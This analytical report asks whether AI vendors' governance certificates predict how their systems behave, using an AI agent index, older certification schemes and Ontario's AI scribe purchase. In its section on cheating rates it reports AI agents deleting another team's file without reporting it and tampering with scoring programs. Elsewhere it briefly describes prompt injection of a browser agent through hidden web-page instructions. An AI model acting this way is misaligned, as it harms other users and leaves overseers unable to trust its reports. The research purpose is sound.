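Comparing certificates with published safety tests comes closer to the problem a buyer faces. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used AI agents as of December 31, 2025. They include chat assistants that can operate other software, agents that control a web browser, and platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The index uses public information to fill in 45 fields for each agent, eight of them on safety.

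| What the developer has made public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Adherence to at least one compliance standard | 25 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A safety document specific to the agent, not just its underlying model | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

At least 20 of the 30 agents must therefore have had a documented compliance standard but no published internal safety results, because only five had published any. For these agents, a buyer could find out which standard the developer follows but not how the agent did in the developer's own safety tests.

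The standards include ISO/IEC 42001, as well as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which cover information security. The two security standards can matter a great deal to a customer with confidential data, but they do not cover whether an agent carries out its instructions properly. Staufer and colleagues found that the business platforms define safety mainly through compliance and data security. The platforms also had the largest gaps, with no public information in 66 percent of the safety fields, compared with 44 percent for chat assistants. The researchers call the overall pattern a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish general frameworks but only selectively release the evidence needed to assess risk.

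HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, is one example. Its Breeze platform has compliance certifications and has undergone penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break into a system, but HubSpot publishes neither the method nor the results. Breeze runs on OpenAI's models, and each business that uses it configures its own agents. If an agent sends a buyer the wrong price, the cause could be OpenAI's model, HubSpot's software or the business's instructions, but HubSpot's certifications cover only HubSpot.

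An empty field does not show that a company ran no tests or that its agent behaves badly. Staufer and colleagues did not test any agents themselves. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments. Only one in five Chinese developers had documented compliance standards, but Staufer and colleagues caution that Chinese developers may comply with standards without saying so publicly.

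The index therefore shows that compliance information is much easier to find than safety results, but not whether the agents with certificates behave better than the five without them.

### Why incident counts can mislead

Incidents, recalls and lawsuits are records of things going wrong, but they do not make up for the lack of test results, because they also depend on how many people use a product, how closely anyone looks for faults, and whether whoever finds one reports it.

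Staufer and colleagues found known security incidents or reported concerns for eight of the 30 agents. These included Anthropic's Claude Code, the only agent with public information in all eight safety fields, and Manus, which tied for the fewest with one. Perhaps both were among the eight because security researchers concentrate on products that many people use.

Researchers found in 2025 that Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, could be made to carry out instructions hidden in a malicious web page, an attack called prompt injection. Perplexity has published research on defending against such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet itself. Without one, a buyer cannot tell whether Comet is unusually vulnerable or has received more scrutiny than its competitors.

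Good governance can make a company's record look worse. Suppose two vendors' AI scribes each make 100 serious errors a year, but one vendor monitors its scribe carefully and finds and reports 60 of them, while the other finds and reports only 10. In a study based on reported incidents, the first vendor's scribe would appear six times as dangerous. Recalls have the same problem, because a manufacturer can recall a device only for a fault that somebody has noticed.

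Surveys that ask companies about their governance and their AI incidents also have this problem. In addition, the same manager usually answers both questions, and one who is proud of the company's AI policy may also report its results too favourably. An outside tester who runs every product on the same cases avoids both problems.

### Different models from the same company

The testing firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* for advanced AI models in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Other forms of cheating include tampering with the program that scores the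 task.

Gray Swan tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats every variant five times. The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The rate was 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8 percent for its Gemini 3.8 Flash.

One Gemini model cheats almost eight times as often as another, yet any claim about how Google manages AI risk would apply equally to both. Google signed the White House commitments in 2023 and was among the six companies with the highest scores for disclosure. A customer could not have inferred this difference from either fact.

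A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if all runs of a scenario came out the same, leaving only 25 independent cases per model, the gap would be almost five times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). Smaller gaps are less certain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, but its confidence interval is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so it may not be much better than Gemini 4 Neon.

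Cheating rates still differ by developer. The seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were also among the top six companies for disclosure in the White House study. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent of runs, and its developer, xAI, was not one of the 16 signatories. This is weak evidence that companies which keep their public promises build more honest agents, because the comparison covers very few companies, the disclosures are about two years older than the models, and Google does not fit the pattern. The companies also differ in money, staff and training methods, any of which could affect both disclosure and cheating.

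A model that does badly on cheating may do well on another behaviour. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection. Gray Swan also reports a cheating rate of 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and a rate of 30.7 percent on its test of manipulative tactics. A clinic could not use any of these figures to predict how often a scribe built on the model will name the wrong drug.

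Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents customers from judging whether each scenario is a fair test. It pays for the public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The rate also depends on the definition and the method of detection. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. A language model reads the record of each run to find such cases. Because it may miss some, the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. UK AISI's rates are therefore not directly comparable with Gray Swan's, even for the same model.

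### Workday's certificates and the lawsuit against it

Workday is a useful example because outside assessors have examined its governance and its product is the subject of a public dispute. More than 11,000 organisations use its software, which includes tools for screening job applicants.

When Workday announced its ISO certificate and NIST attestation in June 2025, it said this step "directly addresses any concerns" about how it identifies and reduces AI risks to human rights and safety. In an account that NIST hosts, Workday says it took part in every stage of the NIST framework's development and based its product risk evaluation on it.

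The assessments cover less than Workday's announcements might suggest. Workday says that Coalfire evaluated its "AI processes" against the NIST framework, and that the certifier Schellman certified its "program" to ISO 42001. It also says the evaluations validate its commitment to high standards, "including fairness testing". An employer may infer that Workday has a procedure for testing fairness, but the announcements give no results, such as how often the software recommends older and younger applicants with the same qualifications.

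In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a job applicant, alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against applicants because of their race, age or disability. Workday denies this.

The lawsuit does not establish how the software behaves either. Its claims are allegations, and a case like this can end in a settlement, or be decided on whether a software vendor is responsible for employers' decisions, without a court determining how the tools treat different groups. Mobley sued in 2023, two years before the announcement of the assessments. Even if he proved everything he alleges, that would not show that the certified programme had failed, because Workday may have changed its tools in the meantime. A company whose software screens applicants for thousands of employers is also more likely to be sued than a small competitor with software of the same quality.

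A direct test would use pairs of applications that are identical except for a sign of the applicant's age, such as the year of graduation. Suppose the software recommends 300 of 1,000 applications that suggest a younger applicant and 240 of the 1,000 matching applications that suggest an older one (the figures are invented). The older group's rate is 80 percent of the younger group's. The bias audits that New York City requires for some hiring tools calculate similar ratios. The difference between the rates is 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 4 points. The result might not hold for every employer, because each can set its own criteria, but it would be evidence about the software.

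Workday's certificate also gives employers little reason to choose it over its competitors. Dayforce has the same two credentials, and Eightfold's *Certified, recognized, trusted* announces an ISO 42001 certificate that covers the company as a developer, provider and user of AI.

### A study that would answer the question

Researchers could test many vendors' products on the same task before and after some vendors become certified, to find out whether conformity predicts or improves behaviour. AI scribes would be a good choice, because the task is similar everywhere and reviewers can check the notes.

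The researchers would first need a list of vendors that includes some with no interest in certificates. Directories such as TrustAtlas' *AI vendors aligned with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* can help with part of the list. It includes the scribe makers Abridge and Nuance, but it is anonymous and the researchers would have to check every entry. Ontario's tests of AI scribes, part of a public purchasing process, suggest that vendors will take a common test when a contract depends on it.

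Before testing, the researchers would record and publish each vendor's conformity claims, including the framework's version, the certificate's scope and who checked the claim. Otherwise they could decide after seeing the results which claims count as conformity. They would also record which language model each scribe uses. Nearly all the agents in the AI Agent Index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so an improvement in one of these could reduce errors at many vendors at once, certified or not.

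The researchers would then run the same recordings through every scribe, using ordinary customer accounts so that vendors could not supply a special version. Reviewers would check the notes for wrong drugs without knowing which vendor produced each note or whether that vendor was certified. About a year later, after some vendors had been certified, the researchers would repeat the test with new recordings of the same kinds of visit.

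Measuring the errors that remain after a clinician has reviewed the note would also be useful. Simons and Broniatowski argue that governance should apply to the "AI system-in-use", which includes the people who rely on the software and how they work. A certified vendor might train clinicians better and so prevent harm without improving the scribe.

The number of vendors needed depends on how large the effect is and how much vendors differ for other reasons. For the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the approximate number in each group is

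n = 15.7 × σ² / d²

where d is the true difference between the groups' averages and σ is the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the vendors' results within a group.

Suppose scribes from certified vendors name the wrong drug in an average of 9 of 1,000 notes and scribes from other vendors in 12, so d is 3 per 1,000. Suppose also that vendors' true error rates have a standard deviation of 6 per 1,000. Testing each scribe on 1,000 notes adds chance variation with a standard deviation of about 3.2 per 1,000. The variance σ² is then 6² + 3.2², or about 46, and the study needs about 80 vendors in each group.

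Comparing each vendor with its own earlier result removes the lasting differences between vendors. The numbers below assume that vendors' rates also change over the year for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 3 per 1,000.

| Design | Notes per vendor in each test | Vendors needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 1,000 | about 80 |
| One test | 5,000 | about 66 |
| Tests before and after | 1,000 | about 51 |
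| Tests before and after | 5,000 | about 23 |

With a single test, checking five times as many notes barely reduces the number of vendors needed, because most of the variation is between vendors. With tests before and after, it reduces the number from 102 to 46. Checking the 460,000 notes in the 46-vendor study, at ten minutes each, would still take 38 people a year. The 102-vendor study, with 1,000 notes per test, would take 17 people a year, if that many vendors could be found. If the true effect were half as large, every figure in the last column of the table would be four times as high.

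The first round of tests would show whether the vendors that later obtain a certificate were already better. If both groups start at 12 per 1,000 and only the certified group falls to 9, certification probably helped. Some doubt would remain, because a vendor might hire better engineers at the same time as it applies for a certificate.

Offering free help with certification to a random half of the vendors would address that doubt. But some vendors would refuse the offer, and some who weren't offered help would get certified anyway. If 70 percent of the vendors offered help and 10 percent of the rest became certified, the average difference between the groups would shrink from 3 per 1,000 to 1.8 per 1,000, and the study would need about 64 vendors in each group instead of 23.

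A finding of no difference would not rule out a small improvement. With 23 vendors in each group and 5,000 notes per test, the 95 percent confidence interval would extend about 2 per 1,000 in either direction, which would exclude an improvement of 3 per 1,000 but not one of 1 per 1,000.

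## What older certification schemes show

No study appears to have compared AI vendors' claims of conformity with the measured behaviour of their systems. Researchers have made similar comparisons for factories, hospitals, chemical companies and websites, where both certificates and outcomes have been recorded for years. How well their findings apply to AI varies by scheme.

### Workplace injuries

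OHSAS 18001 was a standard for managing health and safety at work, and the basis for today's ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required an organisation to have certain procedures but set no limit on injuries.

In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certifiers with Bureau of Labor Statistics injury figures for individual US workplaces. Certified workplaces were safer on average, partly because the workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones.

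To find out whether certification also had an effect, the researchers matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had looked about equally likely to seek a certificate, and compared how the two groups changed over time. In an invented example, both groups start with 10 injuries a year, and the uncertified group falls to 9 while the certified group falls to 7.2. The effect attributed to certification is only the difference between 9 and 7.2, which is 20 percent of 9. The researchers estimated that certification reduced all injuries and illnesses by 20 percent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24 percent.

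Matching can only adjust for recorded differences, so the estimated effect of certification may include the effects of other changes, such as the arrival of a better safety manager. Employers also report their own injury figures. Certification might lead them to record injuries more completely, which would hide some of the benefit, or give managers a reason to leave some out.

A more recent study from Ontario suggests that the benefit depends on the kind of company. Macpherson and McLeod (2026) compared firms certified under the province's Certificate of Recognition programme with similar uncertified firms. Injury rates fell more at certified construction firms than at uncertified ones, though the effect was smaller and less certain in earlier years. The researchers found no effect in small firms or outside construction.

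This is the most encouraging evidence for ISO/IEC 42001, because it shows that a certificate for procedures can both identify better organisations and improve them. However, an employer controls most of what causes injuries on its own site, and a factory changes slowly enough that last year's audit is still fairly accurate. A scribe vendor may depend on another company's language model, which can change overnight. The improvement may also be too small. If certification reduced wrong drugs by the same 20 percent, a scribe that recorded the wrong drug in 12 of every 1,000 notes would still do so in almost 10, which is too many for a clinic that needs fewer than 1.

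### Pollution under ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is the equivalent standard for environmental management. Its monitoring and penalties are weak, which might let companies join and then do very little. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that, among more than 3,000 US facilities that count as major sources of air pollution under the Clean Air Act, certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. A companion study of nearly 3,700 facilities (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that certified facilities also complied better with the law than they would have without the certificate, even after allowing for their earlier compliance records. Both results depend on how well the statistics correct for differences between facilities that choose to join and those that don't.

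Other studies of ISO 14001 have had mixed results, possibly because the effect is concentrated at a few sites. *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019) estimates the effect for US makers of transport equipment, separating sites with low and high toxic releases. A working version of the paper reports that certification reduced on-site releases only among the 10 percent of sites with the highest releases, and that it did not reduce off-site releases. The study covers one industry, so the pattern may not hold in others.

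An AI vendor could similarly improve what it measures without improving anything else. If its management system tracks wrong drug names, its engineers might make the scribe leave a blank whenever its confidence in a name is low. That would reduce wrong names but could increase omissions, which nobody tracks.

### Accredited hospitals

American hospitals need either accreditation from a private body or an inspection by their state to treat patients under Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared hospitals that took each route. It covered 4.2 million Medicare admissions, for 15 common medical conditions and six kinds of surgery, at 3,337 accredited and 1,063 state-inspected hospitals. The comparison adjusted for patients' age, sex, poverty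 and other illnesses, and for the hospital's region, size and type.

| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Death within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmission within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmission within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

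The mortality figures from Lam and colleagues are best read as weak evidence that accreditation has a small benefit, so their conclusion that it is not associated with lower mortality may be slightly too strong. Accredited hospitals had 4 fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions for medical conditions, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 8. This difference missed the study's threshold for significance, which was stricter than usual because the researchers tested four main outcomes. Accredited hospitals did clearly better on medical readmissions and clearly worse on patients' ratings.

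Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, which accredits most hospitals, did about as well as those accredited by its competitors. Kayfes (2026), in *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, found similar results in newer data on 1,043 large hospitals. The Joint Commission typically surveys a hospital every three years, while its competitor DNV visits every year and also requires a certificate for quality management. The two groups differed significantly on only one of 24 measures, deaths from heart failure, where Joint Commission hospitals did better. With 24 measures, chance alone would produce about one such result. Kayfes did not adjust for differences between the hospitals, so the annual visits could have a real effect that the comparison missed.

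The main weakness of the 2018 study is its comparison group. State inspectors visit the hospitals in that group without warning, so the study compares two kinds of inspection and cannot show what would happen without any. About 93 percent of the state-inspected hospitals also have fewer than 100 beds, against 34 percent of those the Joint Commission accredits, and it is hard to adjust fully for a difference that large. On the other hand, richer hospitals are probably more likely to seek accreditation, which should have made accreditation look better than it is.

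In a column published after the study, Pellegrini (2019) counted 170 articles with a statistical analysis, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification and four were negative. This count gives a small study of paperwork the same weight as a national study of deaths, and researchers may be less likely to publish a study that finds no effect. Pellegrini argues more convincingly that studies should look at the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. Lam and colleagues note that inspectors still concentrate on a hospital's structures and processes, which may be why deaths hardly differ. The Joint Commission's new AI certificate also concentrates on structures and processes.

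How well a hospital meets accreditation standards seems to be more informative than whether it is accredited. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021), a systematic review, covers 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 found benefits and five did not. Several of the studies that found lower mortality compared hospitals that complied closely with the standards with hospitals that complied poorly. Most of that evidence comes from two schemes, one American and one Danish, and well-run hospitals may simply be good at both compliance and medicine. A clinic still has reason to ask a scribe vendor for the full audit report, including any nonconformities, because the certificate alone doesn't show whether the vendor passed easily or barely.

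Inspections can also have an effect that soon wears off. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during Joint Commission inspections between 2008 and 2012 with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. According to Lam and colleagues' summary, mortality was lower in the week of the visit and then returned to its usual level. Selection can't easily explain this, because each hospital was compared with itself and the timing of patients' illnesses doesn't depend on inspections. The most likely explanation is that staff were more careful while they were being watched.

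Annual audits of AI systems could have the same problem. A vendor may check its AI scribe's notes thoroughly in the month before the auditor arrives and hardly at all the rest of the year. A tester who uses an ordinary customer account at an unannounced time would get a more accurate view of the notes clinics receive.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the entire chemical industry's reputation. Five years later the industry's American trade association created Responsible Care, a set of codes with more than 100 management practices, and required members to adopt it. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), explain that the codes "set standards for inputs but not for outputs". One code required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases"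 without specifying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year and reported it to the association, which had never expelled anyone for falling short.

King and Lenox used emissions data that plants must report to the US government. The data cover 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more than predicted.

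Dirtier companies were more likely to be members. That may have been partly because they had more to gain from the programme's reputation, but larger and better-known companies also joined more often. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. But toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could still have truthfully advertised a large improvement after joining.

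The evidence that the programme made members worse is not strong. When King and Lenox compared companies only with themselves, before and after joining or leaving, the difference was no longer significant. That test had little data to draw on, since most members belonged from the start. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The evidence suggests that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress on pollution, and that membership was a poor guide to which companies were clean.

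The same programme may have reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that participation prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 percent. To account for differences between companies that joined and those that did not, they used regulatory pressure over pollution, which made companies more likely to join. They assumed that this pressure had no other influence on accidents, which is questionable because it might also lead a company to improve its safety. When they compared similar plants instead, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15 percent on the same baseline.

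Perhaps the programme did more about accidents because an explosion harms the company that owns the plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, a buyer of AI should expect a voluntary framework to do most about failures that hurt the vendor, such as outages and leaks of its own data. If a clinician signs off an AI system's output without noticing that it names the wrong drug, the error hurts the patient, and the vendor may never hear of it.

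The trade association later made outside certification compulsory from 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared 1,136 facilities inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no significant effect of the change on the number or severity of accidents. Accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the result counts against the idea that outside auditing is enough to make a process standard effective.

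### A privacy seal that pointed the wrong way

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that certified sites' privacy practices. Microsoft and eBay displayed it, but so did a company whose advertising software was known to install itself without users' consent. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) used about half a million of the most popular websites to test whether the seal was a sign that a site could be trusted.

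To measure how sites really behaved, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave a different email address to each sign-up form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

| | With TRUSTe seal | Without TRUSTe seal |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy sites | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy sites | 50 | 13,148 |

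About 5.4 percent of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of those without it. The table also gives everything needed for a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often trustworthy sites had the seal than untrustworthy ones:

(874 / 516,183) ÷ (50 / 13,198) ≈ 0.45

A ratio below 1 means the seal was evidence against the site. With a sample of this size, the true ratio probably lies between 0.34 and 0.59. A user who was 50 percent confident in a site before seeing the seal should have been 31 percent confident afterwards. The absence of a seal carried almost no information, because more than 99 percent of both kinds of site did not have one.

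TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' descriptions of their own practices. According to Edelman, it had revoked only two certificates in ten years and had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without requiring any member to change anything. An untrustworthy site therefore risked little by applying and had more to gain than a site with a good reputation.

TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes wrongly rated sites as untrustworthy. It also said that some of the worst sites Edelman named had left the programme, and that another had appeared on its customer list through a database error. The complaint about what SiteAdvisor measures is partly fair, since a site could follow TRUSTe's rules and still send hundreds of emails a week. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But SiteAdvisor's mistakes would produce his result only if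 they affected sites with the seal more often. That could happen if those sites were more complex and had more ways to fail a test. When Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, those with the seal were still significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

A stricter competitor, BBBOnLine, did better, though the evidence is limited. It evaluated applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Of the 287 sites with its privacy seal, three were untrustworthy, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. Because there were only three such sites, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 7.5. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, Edelman's estimate for this seal was also negative, but not statistically significant. The strict checks were also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants,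 and it later closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

TRUSTe's early members were more trustworthy than its later ones. Edelman rated none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 as untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 percent of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. He had to use the sites' later behaviour as a proxy for their behaviour at the time, so the trend is approximate. He attributes it to respectable founding members, who gave the seal a good name that less respectable sites then found worth buying.

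The same could happen to AI certificates. If buyers start to require ISO/IEC 42001, the good record of the first certified companies will give a clinic little evidence about a vendor certified several years later.

### A defence contractor's score

The schemes discussed so far show whether conformity predicts an outcome. A case from military contracting shows that a company's account of its own conformity can also be badly wrong.

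MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company, had contracts with the US Army and Air Force that required it to implement every security control in NIST SP 800-171, a standard for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' systems. Contractors reported how fully they had implemented the controls as a score from −203 to 110. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* (2025), the company reported a score of 104 in January 2021, but in July 2022 an outside consultant told it that its score was −142. The consultant had found 78 percent of the required controls missing (Foley & Lardner, 2025).

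MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, eleven months after the consultant's finding and three months after the government subpoenaed it. For most of that time, the military was relying on a score that the company had good reason to think was wrong by 246 points. The independent assessment did not help the buyer because the result went only to the company.

A whistleblower exposed the case and received $851,000 of the settlement. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts it as the ninth settlement in a Justice Department campaign against false claims about cybersecurity, and the third to centre on NIST controls. According to Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025), it was the first settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its own score promptly after an outside assessor gave it a lower one.

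Contractors whose cases end in a settlement are not a representative sample, so this case cannot show how common inflated scores are. It also provides no evidence that the missing controls led to harm, since the settlement, as Foley & Lardner point out, does not mention any breach.

The Defense Department has since started to rely less on self-reported scores. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme, which it began writing into contracts in November 2025, many contractors that handle sensitive information will need an outside assessor to check the same NIST controls. A contractor that reports a low score may lose the contract, while one that inflates its score is usually caught only if somebody inside the company complains. An outside assessor with no stake in the contract has no such reason to inflate the score, and a buyer that receives the result directly does not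 have to wait for the contractor to pass it on.

A false claim about AI would be harder to expose. SP 800-171 lists specific controls and the Defense Department has a formula for scoring them, so the consultant could show that the score of 104 was wrong. The NIST AI framework has no such list or formula, so two honest assessors could disagree about whether a scribe vendor is aligned with it. Outside assessment of AI vendors will therefore achieve less until assessors have something definite to check.

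### What separates the schemes that predict outcomes

| Scheme | Who checked | Consequence of poor performance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHSAS 18001 | An outside certifier | Possible loss of the certificate | Safer workplaces joined, and injuries then fell by about 20% |
| ISO 14001 | An outside certifier | Weak | Larger cuts in emissions, in one industry only at the dirtiest sites |
| Hospital accreditation | An accreditor, through site visits | Eligibility for Medicare payments at stake | Little difference from state-inspected hospitals |
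| Responsible Care before 2005 | The members themselves | No expulsions by the time of King and Lenox's study | Dirtier companies joined and improved no faster, but accidents may have fallen |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | An outside certifier | Possible loss of certification | No detectable further effect on accidents |
| TRUSTe | Mainly the sites themselves | Two revocations in ten years | Sites with the seal were less trustworthy |
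| BBBOnLine privacy seal | The certifier, in more detail | Stricter admission | Perhaps slightly more trustworthy, on very few cases |

There are too few schemes to isolate the effect of any one feature, but they differ most clearly in who joined. Responsible Care and TRUSTe let members largely assess themselves, almost never expelled anyone, and ended up with more than their share of poor performers. OHSAS 18001 required an outside audit, which costs careful companies less, and attracted workplaces that were already safer. Outside audits should likewise attract more careful AI vendors, as long as the auditor requires something a careless vendor cannot buy from a consultant, such as a year of test results.

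Independence helps keep the checks honest, but it does not guarantee better results. Edelman blames some of TRUSTe's leniency on its being paid by the sites it certified. Companies usually pay the certifiers of management systems too, yet OHSAS 18001 certification still predicted fewer injuries. Outside certification had no visible effect on accidents under Responsible Care. Even a reliable independent audit shows only that a company meets the scheme's requirements, which may be weak.

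Penalties probably matter most when someone outside the industry can impose them. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Nuclear power had few companies and little competition between them, so its success may be hard to copy. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King says the more successful programmes have outside pressure on members, from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and impartial evaluation of their compliance. Scribe vendors compete with each other and serve thousands of clinics, so they are more like chemical companies than nuclear operators. A large buyer that cancels contracts after bad test results might be their closest equivalent to a regulator.

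The hospital evidence suggests that inspections work while they are under way. This favours frequent, unannounced checks over a thorough one every three years, especially for AI, because the product itself may change between checks. Such checks also cost less to arrange for AI, since a tester can send a recorded consultation to an AI scribe on any day, without the travel a hospital inspection requires.

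AI lacks outcome data most of all. None of the process standards here set limits on injuries, emissions or deaths. Researchers could evaluate them only because the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the environmental regulator and Medicare were already recording those outcomes. King and Lenox remark that in many industries an investigation like theirs "would be almost impossible". Publishing the data may also have improved behaviour directly, since a company whose emissions are public has a reason to reduce them with or without a certificate.

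When an AI scribe writes the wrong drug in a patient's note, the error leaves no record comparable to that of a workplace injury. An injured worker usually knows about the injury, but the patient may never learn of the error, and the vendor may have deleted the recording that would prove it. A seal for AI could therefore be as misleading as TRUSTe's, and no one might notice for years. Edelman found the problem with TRUSTe's seal because SiteAdvisor had signed up to a huge number of websites and counted the junk mail that followed. The equivalent for AI scribes would be to send every vendor the same recorded visits every year and count the wrong drugs in the notes.

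## Procurement that scores behaviour as well as paperwork

The Canadian province of Ontario has already given many AI scribe vendors the same recorded visits and had medical professionals check the notes. The test was part of a purchase by Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, and found serious errors in the products of vendors that the agency then approved. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) explains how this happened.

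### How Ontario chose its scribes

Supply Ontario wanted a list of approved vendors for doctors, nurse practitioners and other health professionals buying an AI scribe, though they could also buy elsewhere. According to *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026), a Healthy Debate article by two family doctors, physicians were assured that approved scribes met "provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy, and secure data storage".

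Vendors first attested that their products met certain requirements, such as those on security and writing comprehensive notes. Those that did so moved on to a scored stage that included an accuracy test. Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same recordings of two simulated conversations between a patient and a health professional. The vendors ran the recordings through their scribes offline, with no evaluator watching, and returned the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from Ontario Health and OntarioMD, which had helped design the procurement, then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

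| Problem | Approved vendors, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Notes named a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Notes contained fabricated content | 9 |
| Notes missed key mental-health details in at least one test | 17 |
| Notes missed such details in both tests | 6 |
| Vendor filed no outside security report or certificate | 11 |
| Vendor filed no threat and privacy assessments | 5 |

None of the 20 vendors produced two notes free of such errors. Some notes included "no masses found" or described the patient as anxious, when the recording mentioned neither. Others added blood tests or a referral for therapy to the treatment plan.

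Supply Ontario was also lenient about paperwork. All 20 vendors declared that they had the required security documents, and the agency approved them whether or not they sent any. When a vendor filed an outside security report, evaluators checked whether it had arrived on time and noted any exceptions, but not whether it covered the risks of AI. Vendors had to describe how they controlled bias but did not have to supply test results. A buyer that relies on documents can therefore fail even by its own standard if it doesn't insist on seeing them.

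### How the points worked

The scored stage had 530 points, and a vendor needed 371, or 70 percent, for approval.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| System security controls | 63 | 45 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as templates and languages | 47 | 43 |
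| Interface, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Outside security report | 20 | 7 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 3 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

Accuracy was worth less than 4 percent of the total, and no criterion had a minimum score. A vendor with zero for accuracy, bias controls and system security controls could still reach

530 − 20 − 10 − 63 = 437

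If it also filed no outside security report and no threat or privacy assessments, it could reach 407, 36 points more than it needed.

Presence in Ontario, which included ownership, local partnerships and the location of the headquarters, was worth 159 of the 530 points, almost eight times as much as accuracy. The minimum score was 371, so a vendor with no presence there needed full marks on everything else, while a vendor with all the local points needed only 57 percent of the rest. A government may reasonably want to support local companies, but under these rules the points for a Toronto headquarters could easily offset those lost when a scribe named the wrong drug.

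The average approved vendor would still have passed, with 393 points, without its 12 points from the accuracy test. Vendors closer to the pass mark may have needed theirs.

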